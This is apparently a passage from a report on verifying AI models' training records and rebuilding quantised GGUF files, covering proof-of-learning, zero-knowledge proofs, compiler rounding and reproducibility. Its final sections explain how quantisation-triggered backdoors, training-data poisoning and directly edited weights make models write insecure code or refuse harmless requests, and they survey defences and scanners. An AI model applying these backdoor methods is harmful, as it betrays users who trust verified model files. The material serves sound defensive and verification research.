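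### Why auditors rarely repeat the training

The obvious way to test a training record is to repeat the training it describes and check whether the result is the same model. This is possible for a small model, but the cost alone usually rules it out for a large one.

A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six calculations per weight for each token, or piece of text, in the training data. If Heron's 70 billion weights were trained on 15 trillion tokens, rerunning the training would take 6.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, or about 4.4 million hours on a GPU that performs 400 trillion useful calculations a second. At $2 an hour, the auditor would pay nearly $9 million, and even with 2,000 GPUs the rerun would take three months. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for monitoring large training runs, rejects full reruns because checking every run this way would cost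 as much as all the original training.

The auditor would probably not get the same weights anyway. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions affects the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Thousands of GPUs working together may add numbers in a different order each time, and the tiny differences grow over a long training run. Developers can force a fixed order, which usually slows training, but the auditor would still need very similar hardware and software.

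### Checking parts of a training run

An auditor can instead repeat a few short stretches of training. In proof-of-learning, the developer saves intermediate checkpoints and records which data it used between them. The auditor picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, retrains from the first and checks whether the result is close to the second.

Because the match only has to be close, a cheat can try to stay within the permitted difference. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposes using proof-of-learning to show that a developer trained only on licensed data, but acknowledges that no version of the technique had a formal security guarantee. The paper also expects companies to be reluctant to hand over their intermediate weights.

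*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) added two checks. The developer must commit to a random seed in advance, so it can't pick a convenient one later. The auditor also tests whether each checkpoint does unusually well on the data it is supposed to have just seen, since models briefly overfit to recent examples. The paper's methods caught all attacks on proof-of-learning known at the time.

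But a model that has learned the declared data may have learned something else too. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) found that the overfitting test could not reliably detect extra data. Their own system watches the training as it happens:

1. After every update, it computes a small fingerprint of the weights by multiplying them by a fixed set of vectors.
2. It adds this fingerprint and a hash of the data to a signed chain of records, so that each update has to start where the previous one ended.
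3. It picks about 1% of the updates at random and repeats them exactly.

If the developer makes k false updates and each has a 1% chance of being repeated, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.99ᵏ. That is 1% for a single false update, 63% for 100 and more than 99% for 500. The fingerprints provide some further protection. When Liu and Sharma tried to alter a finished model without changing its fingerprint, the system detected every version whose behaviour had changed meaningfully.

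Training a model with 2 billion weights on two GPUs took at most 19% longer with this method and used at most 11% more memory. The method is therefore practical for university research and perhaps for much larger models, though nobody has yet shown that it works at Heron's size.

The tests spread the false data evenly through the run, and a developer who needed only a few bad updates would be much more likely to escape detection. A more serious problem is that the checks run on the developer's own computers. The fast version relies on a disguised program and assumes that the developer cannot copy or modify it. Liu and Sharma state this assumption openly, but it is a big one when the developer has a strong motive to cheat, and researchers have broken many published schemes for hiding keys in software this way.

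### Mathematical proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers involved or requiring the auditor to trust the developer's computer.

Proofs of training are slow to produce. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), a proof must cover running the model, calculating the weight changes and applying them, at every step. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, report that an earlier system, Kaizen, needed about 15 minutes to prove one step for VGG-11, an image-recognition network far smaller than Heron. At that rate, a modest job of 1,000 steps would take 250 hours to prove. A full training run for a large language model has far more steps, and each step involves far more computation.

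Liang and colleagues get around this by proving what a model can do instead of how the developer trained it:

1. The auditor chooses what to measure, such as how well the model predicts text.
2. The developer commits to the weights, which fixes them without revealing them.
3. Only then does the auditor reveal the test texts.
4. The developer runs the model and proves that the committed weights produced the score.

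The order stops the developer from tuning the model to the test. The main calculations took 41 to 59 seconds to prove for models with just over a billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The auditor could check the result in under half a second. These figures come from benchmarks of separate operations, so a complete proof may take longer. The proof applies to a copy of the weights rounded to whole numbers, which may behave slightly differently from the original.

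Liang and colleagues offer a practical proof that Heron's developer could use to show that the model reaches a certain score, but not that it was trained on the datasets in its record. A backdoored model could also pass, unless the auditor happened to include the trigger in the tests.

### Secret and restricted data

A developer who wants to publish its training data may be unable to, for example because a licence forbids redistribution or the data contains medical records. Trained models can also memorise private examples, so publishing the weights or intermediate checkpoints can reveal some of the data.

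A hash lets the developer commit to the data without publishing it. A court or auditor who later sees the dataset can check that its hash matches the record. If each entry is hashed separately, an outsider can uncover short or predictable entries by hashing likely guesses and looking for a match. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random value to each entry before hashing it, and showing that value only to the court or auditor.

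Deletion causes a harder problem, because nobody can check the original hash once part of the dataset is gone. Privacy law may require the developer to remove someone's data, or a licence may run out. An independent auditor could help by examining the data soon after training and signing a report. Everyone else would have to trust the auditor, but that is better than relying only on the developer.

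Heron's volunteer has an easier task, since the original weights and the quantising tool are both public. Only the sample text used to compute the importance matrix might be private. The volunteer can withhold that text and publish the matrix, which contains only statistics and is the only other input someone needs to repeat the quantisation.

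## Rebuilding a quantised file to check it

Quantising changes the bytes, so the developer's signature on Heron's checkpoint doesn't cover the 40-gigabyte file on the laptop. The volunteer's signature shows who published that file but not whether they quantised it honestly.

To check that a volunteer's quantised file came from the developer's checkpoint, someone has to quantise the checkpoint again and compare the hashes of the two quantised files. If the hashes match, users don't have to rely on the volunteer's account of how the file was made.

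### Reproducible builds

People who install ordinary software have a similar problem. Most download ready-made programs and can't tell whether they match the public source code. The Reproducible Builds project (2026) aims to let several independent people compile the same source and confirm that they all get the same result. Levsen (2026), in *reproduce.debian.net*, defines a build as reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can make a bit-for-bit identical copy.

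Debian measures this in two ways. The older test builds each package twice under deliberately different conditions. In bookworm, the 2023 release, 96.9% of packages came out identical. For forky, the release now in development, Reproducible Builds gives 95.4%. The newer test rebuilds the packages Debian actually distributes, using a saved record of the original build environment. In May 2026, 97.2% of forky's packages for ordinary PC processors matched.

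That month Debian also began to enforce reproducibility. Gevers (2026), in *bits from the release team*, announced that Debian would block new packages from the next release if they failed the newer test, and would also block updates that made a reproducible package stop matching. Maintainers can ask for exceptions. In a follow-up message, Gevers argued that the newer test is the one that matters to users, because it covers the programs they run. That test is also the closer model for checking Heron, since the laptop's owner wants to rebuild one particular published file.

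Users can rely on other people's rebuilds instead of doing their own. Reproducible Builds describes a demonstration in which a Debian machine queries two independent rebuilders about each package and installs it only if enough of them have confirmed it. One careful rebuild of the volunteer's file could likewise serve everyone who downloads it.

Levsen points out that insecure software remains insecure when its build is reproducible. Likewise, if a model's source weights are malicious, a correct rebuild would carry them over into the quantised file.

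Most of Debian's reproducibility failures come from dates and folder names that end up in the finished program, and programmers can usually remove them. Quantised models are harder to reproduce because the differences can be in the weights.

### How a block of weights becomes four-bit codes

For each small block of weights, a quantiser picks a scale and divides every weight by it. It rounds each result to a whole number, called a code, and stores the codes and the scale. A program that runs the model multiplies each code by the scale to get an approximate weight back.

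Suppose a block has four weights and the quantiser tries a scale of 0.16. Four bits allow 16 different codes, which in this example run from −8 to 7:

| Weight | Weight ÷ 0.16 | Stored code | Code × 0.16 | Size of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 6.875 | 7 | 1.12 | 0.02 |
| 0.89 | 5.5625 | 6 | 0.96 | 0.07 |
| −0.52 | −3.25 | −3 | −0.48 | 0.04 |
| 0.35 | 2.1875 | 2 | 0.32 | 0.03 |

The original block takes 64 bits when stored as 16-bit numbers. The quantised block takes 32, with 16 for its codes and 16 for the scale. Real blocks contain more weights, so the scale takes a smaller share, but scales are still one reason Heron's file is about 40 gigabytes rather than the 35 it would be at exactly four bits per weight.

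Some formats calculate the scale directly. In *ggml quants*, a copy of llama.cpp's quantising code, a five-bit format divides the block's largest weight by −16. Other formats, including the k-quants that make up most of a Q4_K_M file, try several scales and keep the one with the smallest total error. K-quants group their blocks into superblocks of 256 weights, and some also store a minimum value for each block. If the volunteer supplies an importance matrix, errors in important weights count for more.

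With a scale of 0.16, the errors in the example add up to 0.16. With a scale of 0.17, the codes are 6, 5, −3 and 2, and the errors are 0.08, 0.04, 0.01 and 0.01, which add up to 0.14. The search therefore chooses 0.17. (Real quantisers usually square the errors before adding them.)

### How rounding changes the stored codes

Now suppose the computer keeps only two significant digits. To find the error for the weight 1.1 with a scale of 0.16, it multiplies 7 by 0.16, gets 1.12 and rounds that to 1.1, so the error appears to be zero. With a scale of 0.17, it multiplies 6 by 0.17, gets 1.02 and rounds that to 1.0, so the error appears to be 0.10. All the other products fit in two digits.

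A different computer might do the multiplication and subtraction together and round only at the end. It would get the correct errors of 0.02 and 0.08. The two computers would then choose different scales:

| When the computer rounds | Total error with 0.16 | Total error with 0.17 | Chosen scale | Stored codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only at the end | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 6, 5, −3, 2 |
| After multiplying and at the end | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 7, 6, −3, 2 |

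Both computers ran the same quantiser on the same weights without any tampering, yet the scale and two of the four codes differ. Real computers usually keep about seven digits in this kind of calculation, so the choice of scale changes only when two scales are almost equally good. But a 70-billion-weight model has about 273 million superblocks, and a few near-ties are enough to change the file's hash.

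The operation that rounds only at the end is called a fused multiply-add. Many processors can do it in one instruction, which is faster than two. The compiler, rather than the programmer, usually selects the method, and combining the steps this way is called floating-point contraction. kristerw (2021), in *-ffp-contract=fast*, explains that the GCC compiler allows contraction by default in C++ and in its own version of C, and that an unrelated change elsewhere in a program can alter the result.

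3GPP, the mobile-phone standards body, ran into the same problem with an audio program. According to its *Compiler floating-point operation optimizations causing non-BE behaviour*, Apple's version of the clang compiler turned contraction on by default in version 14, which made the program's output differ before and after a rewrite that should not have affected it. One proposed fix was to compile with `-ffp-contract=off`, which keeps the steps separate.

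### The effect of one compiler setting

In July 2026 a programmer with the username theadamdanielsson reported that contraction was making llama.cpp's quantised files differ between machines. The programmer proposed the same setting for llama.cpp's quantising code in pull request 25353. Wei-Liang Liu and Cheng-Yen Tsai then independently tested whether contraction explained the differences in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, the October 2026 study that also repeated a volunteer's 16-bit conversion exactly.

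They quantised one 16-bit model with 1.5 billion weights on two computers, an Apple machine with an Arm processor and a Linux machine with an x86 processor. On each, they ran the same llama.cpp release both with its default settings and with contraction off. They made four types of quantised file without an importance matrix and repeated every job ten times.

On the same machine, each program produced the same file every time. Between the two machines, the default programs produced different files for every type except Q8_0, an eight-bit type that doesn't search for a scale. With contraction off, the files matched for all four types.

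The default results differed because the Apple compiler used fused multiply-add and the Linux one did not. llama.cpp's standard x86 build of this code is meant to run on older processors too, some of which lack that instruction. If Heron's volunteer used a Linux server and the laptop is a recent Mac, a check with the default settings would probably fail even if nobody had tampered with the file.

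The metadata was identical in every comparison, and all the differences were in the weights. For the Q4_K_M file, changing the setting altered about 0.22% of the weights, mostly by tiny amounts. Liu and Tsai found that the share of differing bytes was larger in models with 7 billion and 14 billion weights, so there is no reason to expect the problem to go away at Heron's size.

Turning contraction off barely reduces quality. Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a sample of text (lower is better), rose from 10.744 to 10.750, or 0.06%. That increase is about the size of the measurement's standard error, so it may be due to chance. The researchers tested only one model on one collection of text, but a harmful effect would be surprising, because the setting mainly changes which of two nearly equal scales the quantiser picks.

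### What 198 popular repositories disclosed

A checker needs more than the compiler setting to repeat a quantisation. Liu and Tsai studied how many publishers disclose everything necessary. In August 2026 they took the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, excluded two that contained no GGUF weights, and examined one file from each of the other 198.

Their protocol required the source weights, the quantiser's version, any importance matrix and a record of the build environment. Downloading every model would have been impractical, so they read only the first 8 to 16 megabytes of each file, which held its metadata. They also searched the repositories' descriptions for details missing from the files.

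| What was available | Repositories |
|---|---|
| Everything the protocol required | 0 of 198 |
| Public source weights and any importance matrix | 148 of 198 |
| The same, with a full-precision GGUF in the repository itself | 111 of 198 |
| The llama.cpp release, named in the description | 19 of 198 |

No file met this requirement, partly because GGUF has no standard field for the compiler, processor or contraction setting. Publishers could have put these details in the description, but none did. Sixty descriptions mentioned particular processors or graphics software, but only in connection with running the model, not making the file.

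The census measures what publishers wrote down, not whether anyone can rebuild their files. A checker who doesn't know the build environment can try a few likely ones. If one of them produces the same weights, the checker no longer needs the publisher's record. The record matters when none of them match, because the cause could be tampering or a compiler the checker hasn't tried.

The researchers expected the environment to matter for 154 of the 198 files, which used quantisation types that involve searching for a scale. They had not shown that it mattered for the other 44, including many Q8_0 files.

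The figure of 148 is also an upper limit, because the researchers counted the source weights as public whenever the original model's weights were, even if the publisher had quantised a modified version. Still, well over half of the repositories had enough public material to make a rebuild worth attempting.

### Rebuilding eight published files

The study's most useful evidence comes from Liu and Tsai's attempt to rebuild eight quantised files. They chose four repositories by the prolific volunteer bartowski, all with versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. Each repository provided a full-precision GGUF, the importance matrix, the llama.cpp release number, and finished files in both Q4_K_M and Q8_0.

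Using only the descriptions, the researchers reproduced one of the eight quantised files, the Q8_0 version of the 7-billion-weight model. Most of the other attempts failed because the publisher had used a customised recipe. For the newer Qwen3.5 models, the publisher had kept some tensors as 32-bit numbers and quantised others to five, six or eight bits. Between 75 and 100 tensors in each model differed from llama.cpp's standard Q4_K_M recipe, but the descriptions named only Q4_K_M.

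A GGUF file lists the type of every tensor, so a checker can recover the quantisation recipe from the published file. *quant_clone*, a free script, reads those types and writes a matching command for llama.cpp's quantiser, but the user still has to supply the importance matrix.

With the recipe and the right contraction setting, most of the files matched. The table counts the tensors whose bytes were identical:

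| File | x86, description only | x86, with recipe | Arm, with recipe and contraction off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B, Q4_K_M | 260 of 335 | All | All |
| Qwen3.5 2B, Q4_K_M | 260 of 335 | All | All |
| Qwen3.5 4B, Q4_K_M | 341 of 441 | All | All |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Q4_K_M | 170 of 339 | No recipe needed | 141 of 339 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B, Q8_0 | 299 of 335 | All | 334 of 335 |
| Qwen3.5 2B, Q8_0 | 299 of 335 | All | 334 of 335 |
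| Qwen3.5 4B, Q8_0 | 393 of 441 | All | All |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Q8_0 | All | No recipe needed | All |

Seven of the eight rebuilt files matched on x86 and five matched on Arm. Two more on Arm almost matched, and their differences are harmless. In each, one tensor contained all-zero blocks, for which the two kinds of processor stored different codes. The codes all have a scale of zero, so the weights come out the same. A strict hash comparison still fails, so a record has to name the processor type even when contraction is off.

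The remaining failure, the Q4_K_M version of the 7-billion-weight model, is more worrying. The publisher had made it with an older llama.cpp release, which adapted its quantising code to the exact processor of the machine that compiled it. The researchers tried six combinations of compiler, processor and setting, and none reproduced the file. For a smaller model made with the same release, four honest rebuilds gave three different results, none of which matched the published file. Nothing suggests that anyone tampered with these files, but a rebuild can't rule it out without more information about the publisher's machine.

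Liu and Tsai compared the tensors instead of hashing whole files because llama.cpp writes the importance matrix's path on the publisher's disk into the metadata. Two untampered files can therefore have different hashes just because the publishers named their folders differently.

Two further tests support the explanation about recipes. The publisher offered the smallest Qwen3.5 model in 23 quantised types. The researchers reproduced none of them from the name alone and all 23 on x86 once they had the recipes. They also tried a 3-billion-weight Granite model from IBM, quantised by the same publisher with a newer llama.cpp release. Its Q4_K_M file matched in 263 of 363 tensors without the recipe and in all 363 with it.

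These results are encouraging for recent files, but they come from one publisher who discloses more than most. They don't show what share of the 198 repositories a determined checker could reproduce.

### Why the publisher has to supply the importance matrix

Liu and Tsai used the publisher's own importance matrix in all of these rebuilds. They then tested whether they could do without it by calculating a new one for the smallest Qwen3.5 model with the same 16-bit weights, the same llama.cpp release and the same sample text, whose hash they checked.

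The new matrix had the same 186 entries as the published one, and each entry covered the same number of pieces of text. But none of the 186 sets of values matched the published ones exactly. They typically differed by about 0.0055% on both the Arm and x86 machines, and the two machines' results also differed from each other.

Each value in a matrix is a sum over a lot of text, so small rounding differences accumulate. The order of the additions also matters, as it does in training. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* discusses the same property of computer arithmetic as a possible reason why language models answer identical prompts differently. Turning contraction off did not change the matrix on the Arm machine. The publisher may have used a summation method the researchers didn't try, perhaps on a GPU.

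The search for a scale can magnify even a difference of 0.0055%, just as it can magnify a rounding difference. When the researchers quantised the model again with their own matrix, 141 of its 335 tensors changed. With the published matrix and the same settings, all 335 had matched.

Heron's volunteer therefore needs to publish the matrix itself, not just a link to the sample text. A successful rebuild with the published matrix proves that the volunteer used that matrix, but not that the matrix is good. A volunteer could choose sample text that makes the quantiser preserve the wrong weights, and the rebuild would reproduce the poor result exactly.

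### When honest builds differ

If the checker can't reproduce the volunteer's build environment, they may have to accept a file that only approximately matches their own rebuild. They then need to decide how much difference to allow.

Liu and Tsai compared pairs of honest four-bit builds of the 1.5-billion-weight model and counted the weights that differed by more than a small fixed amount. These made up between 0.018% and 0.19% of the total, depending on the pair. A checker who doesn't know which environment the publisher used has to allow for the largest difference between honest builds, so Liu and Tsai set the limit at 0.19%.

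With that limit, the test accepted every honest file and caught every file in which the researchers had altered at least 0.2% of the weights at random positions. Smaller changes could pass as ordinary rounding, so up to about 2 million of the model's roughly 1.1 billion four-bit weights could change without being detected. Knowing which two environments to compare would cut that number to about 200,000. The statistical test did not detect a targeted edit.

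For this reason, the researchers recommend exact matching and use the statistics only to describe the risk. If every honest build gives the same file, even a small change to one weight changes the hash. A checker could also keep a short list of acceptable results, one for each likely environment. But such a list can fail when nobody recorded the environment, as with the older release, where none of the three honest results matched.

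### Checking a random sample of blocks

A checker might hope to save work by rebuilding only some of the blocks. Suppose a file has N blocks, someone has altered m of them, and the checker rebuilds k blocks chosen at random. The chance of finding at least one altered block is:

P = 1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the number of samples with no altered blocks divided by the number of all possible samples, so it gives the chance that the check misses the tampering. If 2 of a file's 10 blocks are altered and a checker picks 3 at random, there are C(10, 3) = 120 possible samples, and C(8, 3) = 56 of them contain no altered block. The chance of catching the tampering is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%.

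A model with 7 billion weights has about 27 million superblocks. If someone has altered 100 of them, the formula gives:

| Blocks rebuilt | Share of the file | Chance of catching the tampering |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.4% |
| 10,000 | 0.04% | 3.6% |
| 100,000 | 0.4% | 31% |
| 270,000 | 1% | 63% |
| 800,000 | 3% | 95% |

The fewer blocks an attacker has altered, the more of the file the checker must rebuild to find one. Rebuilding 3% of the file gives a 95% chance only if many blocks were altered. With 10 altered blocks, the same chance requires rebuilding about a quarter of the file, and with one, 95% of it. Sampling is therefore likely to miss an attacker who can do harm with a few small changes.

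Sampling also saves less work than the percentages suggest, because the checker needs proof that each sampled block belongs to the published file. If the publisher has built a hash tree over the blocks, each proof takes about 25 hashes, or 800 bytes. Proofs for 800,000 blocks total roughly 640 megabytes, though this can be lower when blocks share parts of the tree.

The checker must also confirm that the original weights for each block come from the signed checkpoint. An ordinary signature covers the hashes of whole files, so the checker has to download the full-precision model, about 14 gigabytes in this case, even to check a sample. After that, it makes more sense to rebuild the whole file than to sample it. And if untampered builds can differ, a mismatch in a sampled block doesn't prove tampering.

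### What rebuilders can use now

According to Liu and Tsai, pull request 25353 was still open in September 2026, so llama.cpp did not yet turn contraction off by default. The project has since released version 1.0.0, announced on November 13 (Bevenius, 2026, *llama.cpp v1.0.0*), which is newer than any build in the study. Whichever version they use, publishers and checkers can set `-ffp-contract=off` when they compile the quantiser, and should note the flag in the record alongside the version number.

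The programmer who opened the pull request also makes ggufpacker, a tool that packages the inputs for a set of quantised files so that other people can rebuild them. For files made with contraction off, it publishes statements that different machines produced identical results. Older Q8_0 files rebuild exactly, but most older k-quants need an extra file of corrections, and ggufpacker can't issue the same statement for those k-quants. The tool will therefore help more with models that volunteers have yet to quantise than with quantised files people already have.

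Apart from the Granite model, Liu and Tsai tested only Qwen models, with at most 14 billion weights, and they rebuilt published files only for models with up to 7 billion. They used llama.cpp's quantiser, which runs on ordinary processors. Other popular methods, such as GPTQ and AWQ, run on GPUs, where the order of additions can be harder to control. If files made with those methods cannot be rebuilt exactly, a checker may have to rely on a hardware attestation that an approved quantiser ran on the stated inputs.

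## Harmful weights that pass every file check

An exact rebuild of Heron's quantised file shows that the volunteer did an honest job. But as Liu and Tsai acknowledge in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, the rebuild gives no protection if someone prepared the original weights to cause harm.

Such a model is especially hard to notice if it behaves well at full precision and misbehaves only after someone quantises it.

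### How quantising can change a model's behaviour

A quantiser rounds each weight, so many weights get the same code. With a scale of 0.16, every weight between 0.88 and 1.04 gets the code 6, and a program that runs the quantised model turns all of them into 0.96. As long as the scale stays the same, an attacker can change a weight within that range without changing the quantised file.

Suppose a tiny model adds two weights and gives a harmful answer if the total is above 1.9. An attacker sets both weights to 0.90:

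| Version | First weight | Second weight | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.80 | Harmless |
| Quantised | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.92 | Harmful |

Attacks on real models use the same freedom across billions of weights. The attacker first trains a model to misbehave and works out roughly how far each weight can move without changing its quantised code. They then retrain the model to behave well while keeping the weights inside those limits. The full-precision model passes its tests, but anyone who quantises it gets the misbehaving model.

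*Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues, 2026) proves that two full-precision models can behave differently yet quantise to the same file. Good behaviour in a full-precision model therefore doesn't guarantee that its quantised version will behave well.

Researchers first demonstrated such attacks on small image classifiers. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, extended them to language models with between 1 billion and 7 billion weights. They targeted three simple formats, LLM.int8(), FP4 and NF4, whose rounding limits an attacker can calculate exactly. In one test, an attacked version of the code-writing model StarCoder 3B produced secure code 82.6% of the time at full precision, compared with 70.5% for the original, so a user comparing security scores would have had a reason to choose it. After quantisation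 to eight bits, the attacked model produced secure code 2.8% of the time.

### The attack on GGUF files

The k-quants in most GGUF files seemed harder to attack. Their quantiser searches for the best scale for each block, so changing one weight can change the codes of its neighbours, and it is hard to calculate exactly how far a weight can move without changing any codes. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) found that an approximate range was good enough. The range was based on the distance between each weight and its quantised value, and changes within it usually, though not always, left the code the same.

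They attacked two Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 billion and 3 billion weights, and Llama 3.1 8B. The attacks covered nine k-quant types, from the two-bit Q2_K to the six-bit Q6_K. In separate experiments, they made the quantised model write insecure code, refuse harmless requests, or mention McDonald's in its answers. For Llama 3.1 8B and the popular Q4_K_M type, the results were:

| Measure | Original model, full precision | Attacked model, full precision | Attacked model, Q4_K_M |
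|---|---|---|---|
| Code with no flaw detected | 71.5% | 99.9% | 20.0% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.7% | 1.4% | 24.2% |
| Answers mentioning McDonald's | 0.1% | 0.6% | 86.9% |

An attacker doesn't need to know which type people will use. The researchers also prepared models to misbehave in all nine types at once. Depending on the type, the quantised versions wrote secure code 11% to 44% of the time, refused 21% to 32% of harmless requests, and mentioned McDonald's in 24% to 86% of their answers.

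The attack transferred less well to two other quantisation methods, HQQ and GPTQ. It still made a small Qwen model write insecure code, but the model mentioned McDonald's in only about 1% of its answers. The k-quants in the study were also made using only the weights, not sample text. Heron's volunteer used an importance matrix, which changes the search for a scale, so these success rates may not apply to Heron's file.

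Liu and Tsai tried the published attack code on a model with 0.5 billion weights, but the attack did not work. This is weak evidence against the original result and does not show that larger models are safe, because they describe the run as preliminary and the model was smaller than any in *Mind the Gap*. A small model may have too few weights to hide the behaviour, or the settings may have needed adjusting.

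Dardini and colleagues also made the method work on two translation models, each with just over a billion weights. At full precision, neither model confused friends with enemies when translating military messages from English into Ukrainian. After quantisation, the rate of such swaps rose to up to 85%. The team generated all the messages artificially and acknowledges that the messages' repetitive wording may have made the attack easier to learn.

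### Repairing the model while quantising it

These attacks depend on the quantiser rounding in a predictable way, so a defender can try to disturb the rounding. The simplest method is to add a little random noise to the weights before quantising them. In *Mind the Gap*, noise restored secure code in the quantised models, but the right amount differed between models. Llama 3.1 8B needed about a tenth as much as the 3-billion-weight Qwen model, and the larger amount noticeably harmed Llama. *Mind the Gap* found these levels by trying several and measuring the results. A user who doesn't know what harm to look for can't do this.

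Li, Cai and colleagues (2024) proposed a more selective defence, called EFRAP, in *Nearest is Not Dearest*. It rounds some weights up where ordinary rounding would go down, or the reverse. It favours weights with large rounding errors, because they give an attacker the most room to hide something, and it keeps each layer's output close to the original to preserve accuracy. On an image classifier trained on a standard set of small photographs, three attacks succeeded 97% to 100% of the time without a defence and 1% to 3% with EFRAP. The repaired models were also slightly more accurate than the ordinary quantised ones.

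A later paper, *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026), retested EFRAP on two other image classifiers in eight settings. The attack succeeded at most 5.4% of the time in seven of them, but still succeeded 47% of the time in the eighth.

QuantGuard, described in *Breaking the Rounding Trap* (Zheng, Du and colleagues, 2026), applies a similar idea to language models. It uses a small set of ordinary text to adjust the full-precision weights so that an unmodified quantiser no longer rounds them as the attacker planned. The paper reports tests on six language models with the same three kinds of harm as in *Mind the Gap*, in which attacks on the adjusted models succeeded about as rarely as on a clean model.

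In November, Seo, Park and Park (2026), in *ReQOR*, compared QuantGuard with their own defence. ReQOR runs the quantised model on 50 harmless prompts. At each layer, it gives the full-precision and quantised versions the same input and records how their outputs differ. It then builds a correction that removes the main differences. The table shows how often attacks succeeded:

| Defence | Worst result against three older attacks | Average against a newer attack |
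|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 68% |
| Random noise | 11% | 59% |
| QuantGuard | 63% | 69% |
| ReQOR, small correction | 12% | 7% |
| ReQOR, full correction | 11% | 0.3% |

QuantGuard's 63% was an exception, since its results in the other 35 combinations of model, attack and harm were all below 4%. Its failure against the newer attack is more serious. That attack plants a few very large weights, which stretch the scale until many other weights round to zero. QuantGuard can change whether a weight rounds up or down, but it can't undo the stretched scale.

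ReQOR did best overall, though its developers ran the comparison. They warn that they did not test an attacker who knows about ReQOR and hides the differences from harmless prompts. The small correction increased the memory the models needed by about 3%, and the full one by roughly 75%.

Neither QuantGuard nor ReQOR included GGUF files in its tests, so random noise is the only one of these defences with published results for a file like Heron's. All of these defences try to preserve or restore the full-precision model's behaviour, so they don't help if that behaviour is already harmful.

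### Why a repaired file fails an exact rebuild

A checker who rebuilds Heron's file expects the standard quantiser to produce the same bytes. EFRAP and QuantGuard are designed to produce different bytes. If the volunteer honestly used either one to make the file safer, the file would fail the check, and the checker could not tell the change from tampering.

The volunteer could record the repair as an extra step, with the tool's version, the sample text and every setting, so that the checker could repeat it too. But the checker might still get a different result, because QuantGuard makes many small adjustments in a row and rounding differences between computers could build up, as they did when Liu and Tsai recalculated an importance matrix. It would be safest to publish the adjusted full-precision weights. A checker could then rebuild the quantised file from them exactly, but would still have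 to decide whether to trust the adjustment.

ReQOR avoids most of this conflict because it does not change the quantised weights. Its correction is an adapter, a small set of extra weights that a program runs alongside the model. The quantised file can still match a rebuild, and the adapter can have its own hash.

Adapters need checking as well. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) describes a malicious adapter that activates only when used with a quantised model. Its weights were statistically similar to those of a harmless adapter. The paper proposes testing the adapter with both the full-precision model and the exact quantised model the user plans to run, and looking for new mistakes.

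### Backdoors from poisoned training data

An attacker can also make a model harmful at full precision by planting examples in its training data, a method called poisoning. The harm usually appears only when the input contains a trigger phrase. According to *Mind the Gap*, researchers have demonstrated poisoning at every stage of training, from the first stage on web text to the later one meant to make the model follow human preferences.

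Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that larger models did not take more documents to poison, even though those documents made up a smaller share of their training text. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights from scratch, and added documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size, although the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poisoned documents made up about 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

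The study's result means that a developer can't rely on the size of its dataset for protection. A training record wouldn't help either, because it would list the poisoned documents' hashes along with all the others. However, the study doesn't show that 250 documents would compromise Heron, which is more than five times as large as the biggest model tested. Producing gibberish is also simpler than, say, writing subtly insecure code for one company, and an attacker would still have to get the documents into the training data and past the developer's filters.

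Some attackers can plant backdoors without training data by editing a model's weights directly. In *TrojanMaxxing* (2026), AI agents did this to models that read images and text. The paper also tested quantisation, which some people use as a defence against such backdoors. In one content-moderation model, edited by Claude Opus 5.5, the backdoor still worked every time at both four and eight bits. In the other moderation models, quantisation removed the backdoor but also ruined the model. One of them labelled all harmless and harmful test inputs "Safe".

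### What backdoor scanners can find

A backdoor scanner can't try every possible trigger phrase, so it looks for side effects of the planted behaviour. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) describes one such scanner for open-weight language models. Models tend to memorise poisoned examples, so the scanner first prompts the model to repeat parts of its training data. It then searches that text for fragments that cause unusual patterns in the model's attention and output. The user doesn't need to know the trigger or the harmful behaviour in advance.

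The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that the team had trained to give one fixed response to a trigger, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. That sample is small enough that a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 13. The method also depends on the model having memorised its poisoned examples, and works less reliably when the harmful output varies.

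Wang, Zhang and colleagues argue in *ConfGuard* that most earlier defences fail on language models because they were built for classifiers. ConfGuard monitors the model's answers while people use it. A backdoored model tends to produce its planted response with unusually high and steady confidence, so ConfGuard raises an alarm when it detects a run of words with that pattern. The team reports that the method caught nearly all the attacks they tested, with very few false alarms. Like Microsoft's scanner, it is best suited to a fixed response, and insecure code that differs with every request would probably be harder to detect.

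Quantisation-triggered backdoors are also hard for scanners to detect. Li and colleagues point out that such a backdoor is inactive at full precision, even when the trigger is present, so a scanner has little to find. Many methods also rely on gradients, which measure how small changes to the input or weights would affect the output and are hard to calculate for a quantised model. *Logit Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (2026) concludes that defences against quantisation-triggered backdoors don't work well against ordinary ones, and that no universal defence exists yet.

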